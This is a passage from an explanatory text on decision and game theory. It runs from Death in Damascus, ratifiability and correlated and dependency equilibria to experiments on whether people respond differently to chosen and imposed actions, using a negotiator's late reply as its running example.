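The repeating table is an instance of a more general problem. The negotiator's best reply depends on what the other side will infer from it. That inference depends on what they think bargainers like her do, which depends on what they think she expects them to infer. Harsanyi (1967) called this an infinite regress of reciprocal expectations.

He dealt with the regress by expanding a player's type to include beliefs about the other players' types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with one type of Ann and two types of Bob, which Ann thinks are equally likely. One of Bob's types is certain that Ann will choose a particular action, and the other gives it a probability of 0.2. Since each of Bob's types also has beliefs about Ann's type, these three types are enough to specify beliefs about beliefs to any depth. This lets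 the modeller write down the regress, but it is still a problem because the modeller has to assume that everyone takes the listed beliefs to be the only possible ones.

The regress ends at an equilibrium, where a further step of reasoning would leave behaviour unchanged. With the four-day delay, all patient bargainers and about 51% of impatient ones reply late in equilibrium. The other side's belief after a late reply is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51), or about 0.46, so it adds $46,000. This equals the cost of the delay to an impatient bargainer, so neither side has a reason to change its behaviour.

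Equilibrium analysis works only if each side is right about what the other does. Critics have long asked how players could correctly predict choices they cannot observe in advance. Even when it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, players can hold mistaken beliefs about each other's choices. A shared history or culture might guarantee that their beliefs are correct. Equilibrium analysis is therefore better at predicting how a late reply will be interpreted by a professional buyer who has seen a thousand of them than by someone negotiating for the first time.

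A model in which people reason for only a fixed number of steps assumes less of their reasoning ability, but it can give the wrong prediction for careful reasoners even if the number is large. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, two players gain by making a risky move together, but only in favourable conditions. One player learns the conditions, and their computers exchange automatic confirmations until a message is lost. Under the usual assumptions of rationality, neither player ever makes the risky move, however many confirmations have arrived, although both would if the conditions were common knowledge. Most people would probably make the move after two or three messages, so the fixed-step model may well describe their behaviour better than the equilibrium.

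The negotiator can also avoid the regress by using records of how counterparts reacted to late replies. She can then predict the next reaction without knowing how many steps of reasoning produced it, provided the earlier delays looked to counterparts as this one will. Such a model can be accurate without representing anyone's beliefs, but it describes observers who have adapted to past bargainers. Suppose impatient bargainers consult the same records, see that a late reply is worth an extra $61,000, and start replying late 60% of the time instead of 20%. Once the other side notices, its belief that a late replier is patient falls from 0.66 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. A late reply then brings $39,000 instead of the $66,000 in the records, and bargainers who relied on the old figure have to reconsider whether to delay.

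## Checking that a choice still looks best once it is foreseen

A negotiator may have to reconsider a delay even if nobody else's behaviour changes, because if the other side predicts her well, her decision to reply late is evidence that they have prepared for a late reply. Suppose they can pay for an aggressive outside lawyer in only one of the next two weeks, and she wants her reply to arrive when he is away. While she leans towards replying this week, she expects him to be there, so waiting looks better. Once she decides to wait, she should expect that they foresaw it and booked him for next week, so replying now looks better. They have already made the booking and her decision cannot change it, but whichever week she settles on, she has a reason to prefer the other.

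### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper published the standard case in 1978. A man in Damascus has learned that Death will come for him at midnight. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, and he will escape if Death goes to the city he did not choose. Death is a good predictor and has already chosen where to go.

Let escaping be worth 100 and dying 0, and let Death be right 90% of the time, wherever the man goes. If p is the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo, CDT gives

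U(Aleppo) = 100 × (1 − p)

U(Damascus) = 100 × p.

Suppose he first thinks that Death will probably look for him at home, so p is 0.3. Aleppo is then worth 70 and Damascus 30, and he decides to travel. But his decision is evidence about the prediction, so p rises to 0.9. If he changes his mind, p falls to 0.1.

| Once he has decided on | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 10 | 90 |
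| Damascus | 90 | 10 |

Whichever city he decides on, the other one looks better by 80.

EDT avoids the instability because it evaluates each city given the news that he will be there. Each city is worth 10, so he is indifferent between them, and any cost of travelling is a reason to stay. Reed Richter used cases like this in the 1980s to argue against CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the milder view that they show CDT needs extending.

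A coin can help if Death cannot predict how it will land. Suppose the man commits to follow the coin toss and has no idea which city Death chooses after foreseeing that he will toss a coin. He then has an even chance of escaping, worth 50. Simply picking a city would also be worth 50, so he has no reason to abandon the coin. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. It also works in Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If both are good at predicting each other, each can settle on tossing the coin but not on heads or tails, and the two plans to toss form the game's Nash equilibrium.

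### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey turned this kind of second thought into a test. To check an action a, the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it and works out the probabilities she would then give to the possible states of the world. She uses those probabilities to evaluate every available action, including a:

U(b | decide a) = Σ P(s | decide a) × utility(b, s).

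The action a is ratifiable if no alternative b has a higher value on this supposition.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who has decided to take one box expects the million to be there with probability 0.99. At that probability, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing fails the check. An agent who has decided to take both boxes expects the million to be there with probability 0.01. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing passes.

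Jeffrey introduced the test as part of EDT, to make it agree with CDT about such cases. He later conceded that it does not always succeed. Joyce argued that the motivation for the test appeals to causal relations anyway. This seems right, since the test holds the forecast's probabilities fixed while the agent compares actions, much as an intervention would.

Jeffrey also distinguished a decision from the act it selects, and the two can have different values. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but a driver who decides to do it may get stranded. Paul Weirich and Harper therefore defined ratifiability by supposing that the agent carries out the option, and combined ratifiability with CDT's formula.

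The test picks no action in Death in Damascus because both cities fail it. Too many actions can also pass, as in the earlier game where the negotiator and the other side each put forward one of two draft contracts. She gets 3 if both put forward hers, 1 if both put forward theirs, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the other side wants to match her and predicts her choice correctly 90% of the time.

| Once she has decided on | Value of her draft | Value of their draft |
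|---|---|---|
| Her draft | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Their draft | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both decisions are ratifiable, although one is worth three times as much to her as the other.

Several philosophers have proposed ways to choose when the test does not settle the choice. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett rank two options by how much each beats the other, supposing the agent chooses it. Her own draft scores 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6 and the other side's scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so she should put forward her own.

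Their proposal also gives an answer to a case that Andy Egan used against CDT in 2007. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot, and knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0, and the probability that he has the lesion is 0.8 if he decides to shoot and 0.05 if he decides not to. An assassin who expects to hold fire values shooting at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, so holding fire is not ratifiable. An assassin who has decided to shoot values shooting at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22, so shooting is not ratifiable either. The proposal scores shooting at −22 and holding fire at −8, so it favours holding fire, as most people would. In Death in Damascus both cities score −80, so they remain tied. Jack Spencer has objected that this ranking sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take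 and that has the best prospects, given what taking it reveals.

### Deliberation as gradual adjustment

Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process in which the agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, calculates each option's expected utility, shifts probability slightly towards the options that look better than average, and repeats. This assumes that people can have probabilities for their own acts while deliberating, which Levi denied.

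Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, give a general formula for such adjustments. In a simple case, let qₖ be the probability of choosing option k. Let eₖ be the amount by which the option's expected utility exceeds the average of all the options, weighted by their current probabilities, or zero if it does not exceed it. Then

change in qₖ = (eₖ − qₖ × Σe) / (Λ + Σe),

where Σe adds up these amounts for all options and Λ is what Skyrms called the index of caution. A higher Λ makes the agent adjust more slowly.

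Suppose the man in Damascus gives himself a 20% chance of going to Aleppo. Death will then be in Aleppo with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which makes Aleppo worth 74 and Damascus 26. The weighted average is 35.6, so Aleppo exceeds it by 38.4. With Λ = 100, the probability of going rises by

(38.4 − 0.2 × 38.4) / (100 + 38.4) ≈ 0.22,

to about 0.42. The next two rounds bring it to 0.46 and 0.48, and it approaches 0.5, where both cities are worth 50 and he has no reason to adjust further. With no caution at all (Λ = 0), he would become certain of going, then certain of staying, and would switch for ever.

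Even if the process settles, it may leave the man undecided between several options, with a probability for each. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce accept this, and also accept that he may regret whatever he then does. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality, but Joyce disagrees. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

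Indecision also differs from tossing a coin, although both involve a probability of 0.5. Men who are undecided and just pick a city escape only 10% of the time, because Death still predicts their choice with 90% accuracy, while those who follow an unpredictable coin escape half the time. But at the point of indecision, under CDT the man values the coin and each city at 50, so he would refuse to pay even 1 to use the coin. An onlooker who had watched many such men would advise him to pay up to 40. This seems a more serious problem for CDT than the wavering.

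In the game of drafts, the process leads her to one of the drafts, but which one depends on her initial probability of putting forward her own. If that probability is above 0.1875, she becomes steadily more inclined to put forward her own draft, and if it is below, she moves towards the other side's. Nothing in the procedure justifies one starting point over another. In Newcomb's problem the starting point makes no difference, as long as she adjusts gradually, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every stage.

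When several players deliberate in this way, each must also model the others' deliberations. Spohn and colleagues show for two families of adjustment rules that a player's beliefs stop changing exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium. But these are one player's private beliefs, and the others may have reached a different equilibrium, or none. Players who start with sufficiently similar beliefs can reach the same equilibrium without knowing each other's starting beliefs.

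### Including everyone's action in the state of the world

In the examples so far, the agent decides while everyone else predicts. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, treated all players the same way. In his model, a state of the world specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what each player does. Players receive private information about the state, and each knows their own action but usually not the others'.

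The solution that fits this model is a correlated equilibrium, which is easiest to understand with a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to. Aumann uses these payoffs:

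| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. If the mediator tells a driver to swerve, the other driver is equally likely to have been told to swerve or to dare. Obeying then yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If the mediator tells a driver to dare, the other has been told to swerve, so daring yields 7 and swerving yields 6. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages 5. In the game's Nash equilibria, either one driver gets 7 and the other 2, or both choose at random and average about 4.67.

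The calculation treats the instruction as evidence and the act as an intervention:

E[U | told to swerve, do(swerve)] = 4

E[U | told to swerve, do(dare)] = 3.5.

A driver who hears "swerve" learns something about the other's instruction, but she learns nothing more by disobeying. If she treated her own act as evidence, she would expect 7 from daring and 4 from swerving, because while everyone obeys, a driver who dares always meets one who swerves. She would then disobey, and if the other driver reasoned the same way, they would crash. A correlated equilibrium therefore requires each instruction to pass something like Jeffrey's test, in which a player who has learned the instruction must still find it best to follow.

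Aumann's main result shows that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose all players share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to the states if they had no private information. If every player in every state chooses the best action given what they know, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. This is because an action that is best in each situation where a player takes it is also best on average across those situations, which is all that the definition requires. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can be produced by some arrangement of private information.

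The state of the world includes a player's choice, which may seem to mean that the state forces her to make it. Aumann answers that the model describes the view of an outside observer who does not know what the players want to do. A player needs this view too, because she has to work out what the others believe about her. She guesses what they will do from the information that led to her choice, not from the choice itself.

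He adds that his result does not depend much on whether we call the players' actions exogenous or endogenous, just as astronomers need not decide whether Uranus or Neptune has the exogenous motion. That is fair for an observer who only wants to describe how the players' actions relate. But the distinction matters for his definition of a rational player, which compares the action she takes with others she could have taken while keeping her information the same. That comparison requires her action to vary independently of what she knows.

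Critics have concentrated on the common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that rational players must end up in a correlated equilibrium. Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also shows that without a common prior, both players in a zero-sum game can rationally expect to win 3. The negotiator can hardly assume that she shares a prior with a counterpart from another industry whom she has never met.

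### What would happen after a deviation

Equilibrium reasoning also requires beliefs about things that will not happen. Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Ann intends to cooperate and is certain that Bob will too. Her beliefs about what they will actually do don't determine whether she is being rational, because defecting would get her 3 if Bob would still cooperate, but only 1 if he would then defect as well.

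In *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games* (2016, first published in 1996), Stalnaker distinguishes the players' counterfactual reasoning from that of the theorist who models them. Stalnaker observes that people who deliberate have to consider situations they know will never occur. In a game, they must also consider what others believe about the effects of their choices. A theorist who writes down only the players' probabilities for actual play therefore leaves out part of the players' reasoning.

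Conditional probabilities cannot always tell us what would happen if an agent chose differently. If Ann is certain that she will cooperate, the probability that Bob defects given that she defects is undefined (0/0). Even if it has a value, it measures what her defection would be evidence of, which may differ from what it would cause.

Game theorists usually assume that if one player switched strategies, the others would keep theirs. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, note that earlier work on counterfactuals in games, including Stalnaker's and Aumann's, kept this assumption. Other solution concepts drop it.

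| Solution | Belief about the others if the player keeps to her action | Belief about the others if she switches |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Their equilibrium strategies | The same |
| Correlated equilibrium | Their likely actions, given her instruction | The same |
| Translucent players | What she thinks they will do | What she thinks they would do if she switched |
| Dependency equilibrium | Their likely actions, given her action | Their likely actions, given the other action |

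The first two rule out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they keep the belief about the other player fixed.

### Players who may be seen changing their minds

Halpern and Pass call players translucent if others may detect a change in their intentions and respond to it. In their example, two firms can each sue the other. Suing brings a firm a small reward r and imposes a large penalty p on the other. Before acting, each firm discusses the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak.

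Suppose a firm gains r = $1 million by suing and loses p = $20 million if it is sued. It expects its rival to cooperate, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a decision to sue would leak and that the rival would then sue too. Suing is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, in millions, and cooperating is worth 0. The firm should cooperate whenever the chance of a leak is above r/p, or 5%. The threat is credible because a rival that hears of the leak gains $1 million by suing, whatever the first firm does.

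A translucent player is rational if, given what she believes the others are doing and how she thinks they would respond if she switched, no other strategy would do better than hers. Halpern and Pass ask which strategies remain possible when everyone is rational, each player believes the others would still be rational even if she switched, and so on. If players may hold any beliefs about how the others would respond, the strategies that remain are those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Cooperation survives in Ann and Bob's game because it can bring 2, while defection can bring as little as 1.

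This rules out less than the standard theory does, but it can still rule out many choices. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and anyone who named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. A player who names 1 gets at most 1, and a player who names any other number gets at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 yields at most 2 and naming anything higher yields at least 2.5, so 2 is ruled out as well. The same reasoning eliminates each number in turn until only 10 is left.

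*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the idea to people's actual cooperation in social dilemmas. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability β if she does, and that he will detect a switch to defection with probability α and then defect too. Cooperating is worth 2β to her. Defecting is worth β × (3 − 2α) + (1 − β), so cooperating is better if α × β is above one half. If β is 0.9, α must be above about 0.56.

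The theory's main weakness is that it does not say where beliefs about detection should come from, so a player who wrongly thinks her face always gives her away counts as rational when she cooperates. Halpern and Pass suggest limiting how far beliefs about a switch may differ from beliefs about actual play, but leave the consequences for later work. They avoid adding the leaks and reactions to the game as further moves because this requires a probability for every possible leak, and because it's unclear what a player intends to do if any intention can change after the next leak.

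For the negotiator, the explicit version is probably more useful. If she knows that a broker talks to both sides, she can estimate how often he passes on what he hears and whether the other side would have time to revise its offer. Such a leak is an ordinary causal effect of her decision, so it already counts under CDT. But the leak comes from her decision to delay rather than from the delay itself, so a model that varies only the time of her reply would omit it.

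### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn dropped independence without assuming that anybody detects anything. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts from a joint probability distribution over the players' actions. It is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b) for every alternative a′,

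where b ranges over the other player's actions. The difference from a correlated equilibrium is that the right-hand side uses P(b | a′) instead of P(b | a). This is EDT's formula, applied to all players at once.

The following probabilities form a dependency equilibrium in Ann and Bob's game.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

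If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so her expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The same is true for Bob, so neither expects to gain by switching actions. Each averages 1.5, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. These probabilities do not form a correlated equilibrium, because a player who considered defecting but still thought the other would cooperate with probability 0.75 would expect a payoff of 2.5.

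Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is also a dependency equilibrium, but the formula then needs a probability conditional on defecting, which never happens. Spohn handles this much as Selten did with trembling hands, by first giving defection a small probability. Suppose both cooperate with probability 0.9898, both defect with probability 0.01, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.0001. Cooperating is then worth almost 2 and defecting about 1.02. As the probability of defection shrinks to zero, and mismatches become rare even compared with joint defection, the value of cooperating approaches 2 and the value of defecting approaches 1.

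The definition requires only that some such sequence exists. If the rare defections were independent, a defector would nearly always meet a cooperator and expect a payoff of almost 3. The result therefore shows that players with suitable beliefs can rationally cooperate, but it gives no one a reason to hold those beliefs. Mathematicians still disagree about how to treat these boundary cases. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under a stricter definition, some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

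Dependency equilibrium also allows a great many outcomes. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set. Some of them are bad for everyone. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Spohn and colleagues show that the players can be in a dependency equilibrium in which each always does the opposite of the other and both get nothing, because, given the correlation, neither can expect more from the other action. We could add a rule that players never choose an equilibrium if another is better for all of them. This would exclude the outcome and select cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the rule needs its own justification.

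The main objection is that Ann and Bob act separately, so neither can affect what the other does. Spohn admits that his equilibria look like causal nonsense, but replies that the players' actions may be correlated through a common cause. Spohn and colleagues then consider a sharper version of the objection. If each player's action is an intervention, it has no causes in the model, so the two actions cannot share a cause and any correlation between them disappears. They answer that beliefs and desires cause choices, and that two criminals who have long worked together have had time to shape each other's beliefs and desires before the police separate them.

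This explains how the correlation could arise, but it doesn't show that Ann should rely on it when she compares her options. A follower of CDT can accept the whole history and still say that Bob's choice will be the same whatever Ann does now. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to answer this objection within CDT by modelling the decision as a variable separate from the act.

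Spohn's clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot form the intention tonight. Spohn argues that if you decide firmly before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so the best decision is to drink.

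Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision exists before the forecast and influences it, CDT recommends deciding to take one box. The difficulty is timing, as it was for setting R_A, since most people would first think about the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn suggests they may find they were committed all along, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account.

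In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he says the players are free to maintain the entanglement between their decisions or to break it, in which case they defect. But this freedom partly brings back the instability of Death in Damascus. Once Ann has decided to cooperate, she expects Bob to cooperate too, and if he does, defecting is worth 3 to her and cooperating 2. Cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium that fails Jeffrey's test. She can keep to it only if she refuses to reconsider or thinks Bob's decision would have changed along with hers.

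## Testing whether the reason for an action changes the response to it

Ann's confidence in Bob and the negotiator's forecast of the next offer both depend on beliefs about how another person would respond. Experimenters can test some of these beliefs, including whether people respond differently when the negotiator chooses to delay than when a public coin toss forces her to.

### How the test works

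The experimenter keeps the action and its payoffs the same and varies only whether the actor chose the action or something else imposed it. The responder must know which. The result is the gap

E(response | a, chosen) − E(response | a, known to be imposed).

In the earlier signalling example, the gap is $66,000 − $30,000 = $36,000 for a late reply and $5,000 − $30,000 = −$25,000 for a prompt one. Both gaps come entirely from what the other side infers about her patience.

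If responders react differently to an action when it is chosen than when it is imposed, the cause of the action matters to them, but the difference doesn't show why. They may have learned something about the actor's type, may want to reward good intentions and punish bad ones as an end in itself, or both. If they react the same way, they may care only about consequences, may not have believed that the action was imposed, or may have thought that every type of actor would have chosen it.

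Most experiments of this kind are about fairness rather than patience. They can show the negotiator whether people distinguish chosen from imposed actions, but not how many dollars the distinction is worth in her case.

### Unfair offers and forced trust

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers that responders believed came from a self-interested player, a third party or a random device. Responders were willing to accept lower offers from the random device than from a self-interested player.

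In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) argue that the design had two weaknesses. When offers came from people, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, so unlike participants in the random condition, they had already put themselves in the proposer's place. In another condition, the experimenters made the offers but led responders to believe that other participants had made them, and some responders may have guessed the truth.

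Trust games test the response to kindness. The first player can end the game or hand the decision to the second, who can share the gains or take advantage. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, compared first players who chose to trust with first players whom the rules forced to. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* describes their results as essentially the same as its own. In its own trust game, 21 of 33 second players (64%) cooperated after the first player chose to trust them. In a dictator game, where the other player made no decision, 8 of 24 (33%) did. The difference is large, but with so few players the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 55 percentage points. Forced trust is a cleaner comparison than the dictator game because the first player still moves first and lacks only the freedom to choose the move.

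### Wages set by employers or by chance

Charness (1998), in *Attribution and Reciprocity in a Simulated Labor Market*, divided 122 Berkeley students into employers and employees. In each of ten rounds, an employee received a wage w between 20 and 120 and chose an effort level e between 0.1 and 1. The employer earned (120 − w) × e. The employee earned w − 20, minus a cost that rose with effort. Partners were anonymous and seldom met twice, so a selfish employee would always choose the minimum effort. Only 13 of the 61 employees did. Depending on the session, the wage was set by the employer, a draw from a bingo cage, or the experimenter.

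Employees worked harder for higher wages in every condition, but effort rose more steeply with the wage when the employer had set it (0.0095 units of effort per unit of wage, against 0.0074). After allowing for differences between employees, Charness attributes about a fifth of the wage's effect on effort to the employer's choice. However, the 610 effort decisions came from only 61 people, and the difference is borderline significant in a test that counts each employee once (p = 0.05).

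The difference came mainly from low wages.

| Wage | Employer chose | Bingo cage | Experimenter chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Employees paid a wage below 40 put in more than the minimum effort 2 times out of 50 when the employer had chosen the wage, and 17 times out of 66 when chance or the experimenter had set it. Employees seem to have punished stinginess more than they rewarded generosity. A later version, *Attribution and Reciprocity in an Experimental Labor Market*, concludes that reciprocity and concern about how earnings are distributed both play a major role.

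Falk and colleagues count Charness among several researchers who found little or no evidence that intentions matter when people return a kindness. They suggest another motive may have hidden the effect. Extra effort often cost the employee little and earned the employer a lot, so some employees may have worked hard just to increase their combined earnings, regardless of who had set the wage.

### Gifts and losses decided by dice

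Falk and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then reward A with up to 18 points, or give up as many as 6 points to sanction A, who loses three times that number. A reward only moves points from B to A, so wanting to increase the total gives B no reason to reward A.

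The participants, 112 students in Zurich, played once. A chose the move in one condition, and in the other the experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of each B. The dice were set to produce each move as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and Bs in both conditions saw those frequencies, so that Bs would not resent the dice rolls for being harsher than a person's choices. Each B stated a response to all 13 possible moves before learning which one had occurred.

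The table gives the average effect of B's response on A's points, and what A would have ended up with.

| A's move | Response if A chose | Response if dice chose | A's final points if A chose | A's final points if dice chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 | 9.91 | 16.57 |
| Neither gives nor takes | −0.88 | −0.78 | 11.12 | 11.22 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 | 12.55 | 7.39 |

The two conditions rank the moves in opposite orders. Someone who had only the dice results would conclude that taking 6 points is the best of the three moves. Those results correctly measure how B responds to a move that nobody chose. But a player who took 6 points because of them would do worse than by giving 6, because B would be responding to a decision.

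Bs still responded to A's action when dice determined it, but less strongly. Each extra point that A gave raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose and by 0.3 when the dice did, although the second figure is only weakly significant. All 33 Bs rewarded or punished at least once when A chose, while 30% of the 23 Bs in the dice condition never did. These results count against theories in which people care only about the final distribution of money, which predict no difference between the conditions, and against theories in which people care only about intentions, which predict no response to dice.

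A referee objected that the experiment may exaggerate the gap by asking for responses in advance. The referee suggested that people can imagine their anger at an unfair person beforehand, but may get angry about a bad roll only when it happens to them.

### Learning about the person or rewarding the intention

The players in Zurich were anonymous and never met again, so B could not earn anything by learning what kind of person A was, but B may still have preferred to give money to generous people. Falk and colleagues describe two families of theory that are consistent with the gap. In one, the responder judges the actor's intention by comparing the action with the actor's other options. In the other, which includes models by David Levine and by Charness and Matthew Rabin, the responder uses the action to estimate how kind the actor is.

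In an earlier experiment by Falk and colleagues, responders in an ultimatum game considered an offer of 2 points out of 10. When the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, 44% rejected the offer. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% rejected it. Offering 2 instead of 5 is unkind, and it is also what a greedy person would do, so it is hard to tell whether responders were reacting to the act or to what it suggested about the proposer.

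A sharper test would give B independent evidence about A's type, such as how A had treated somebody else. If B rewards a generous A even when dice determine A's move towards B, then B is responding to A's type itself. If B already knows A's type well and still responds more strongly to a chosen move than to one determined by dice, a preference for rewarding intentions is the more likely explanation.

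If the negotiator knows the size of the gap in cases like hers, she can predict the response to one late reply without knowing what explains the gap. She needs the explanation to apply the figure to other kinds of cases. For example, a counterpart who has known her for years may learn nothing new about her patience from a deliberate delay, but could still resent it.

### Rules that a group votes for

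In these experiments, one person acts and another responds. People also respond to rules they chose themselves, but it is harder to test whether choosing a rule changes the response, because people who choose a rule may differ from those who have it imposed on them.

Suppose that under a certain rule, people who voted for it cooperate 60% of the time and people who voted against it 20%, regardless of how the rule came about. If half the population favours the rule, groups that receive it at random will cooperate 40% of the time. Groups that vote it in will contain more supporters. If three quarters of their members are supporters, these groups will cooperate 50% of the time. Voting then appears to raise cooperation by 10 percentage points, even though it hasn't changed anyone's behaviour.

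Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, removed this selection effect. Groups of four played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator 10. The groups then voted on whether to reduce the lone defector's payoff to 48. In some groups the computer followed the majority, and in others it ignored the votes and decided at random. The computer told the players which method it had used, and they played ten more rounds.

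Because everyone votes, including players whose votes the computer ignores, the experimenters can compare like with like:

E(cooperation | voted in, payoffs, own vote) − E(cooperation | imposed, payoffs, own vote).

In the illustration, supporters cooperate 60% of the time and opponents 20% under both procedures, so this comparison correctly gives zero. In the experiment, however, the fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had voted for it.

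A supporter whose group voted for the fine can also infer that other members probably support it. This could matter a good deal because, even with the fine, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 30/32, or about 94%. Dal Bó and colleagues examined this explanation and concluded that the information from the vote does not account for the effect.

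The result does not extend to every task. In *The democracy effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024) propose a simpler estimate that needs no votes from the groups with an imposed policy. They take the average behaviour of supporters and of opponents in groups that decided by vote, and weight each average by that side's share of the whole population. In the illustration this gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, the same as in the groups with an imposed rule. An earlier version of the paper reports that the method confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in a new experiment, where participants worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This would make sense if voting works mainly by changing what people expect of each other, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

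### Random draws that people can watch

An experimenter who assigns an action at random assumes that people accept the assignment as random and do not react to how it was made. Hnilo (2026) tested this assumption in rural Karnataka, India, in *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*. Marginal Revolution publicised an earlier version of the paper in 2025 in *A new critique of RCTs*.

The programme gave farmers a soil test, advice on fertiliser and a subsidy for farming supplies. The experiment covered 1,667 farmers in 108 villages. In 39 villages, farmers drew balls from a bag in public to decide who would take part. In another 39, a staff member read out names a computer had selected in the office. Between a third and 40% of the farmers in these 78 villages received the programme. In 15 other villages everyone received it, and in the last 15 nobody did. Farmers learned of their selection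 in April 2025, and the soil results arrived in late June. Surveys took place before, between and after these two events.

In the final survey, the programme appeared to reduce farmers' scores on an index of knowledge and information-seeking by 0.12 standard deviations in the lottery villages. In the computer villages, it appeared to raise them by 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between these estimates, 0.15, is only weakly significant. Across the three indices most closely related to farming, the two methods gave significantly different estimates (p = 0.006, or 0.022 after a correction for the small number of village clusters). Across all seven indices, the difference was not significant after that correction (p = 0.21).

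The soil tests probably did no harm. Selected farmers had almost the same knowledge scores in both kinds of village, but unselected farmers scored 0.135 higher in lottery villages, which made the programme look worse there by comparison. Unselected farmers in the two kinds of village already differed before the soil results arrived, in their farming practices and financial management among other things. At that point, the gap between selected and unselected farmers did not differ detectably between the two kinds of village.

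There is reason for some caution about these findings. The main estimates use only the 701 farmers who answered all three surveys, out of 1,197 in the two kinds of village. By the second survey, 26% of farmers had dropped out in lottery villages and 20% in computer villages. The two groups of villages also differed on many characteristics from the start. The trial's registration, *RCTs and Belief Distortion*, listed a planned sample of 120 villages.

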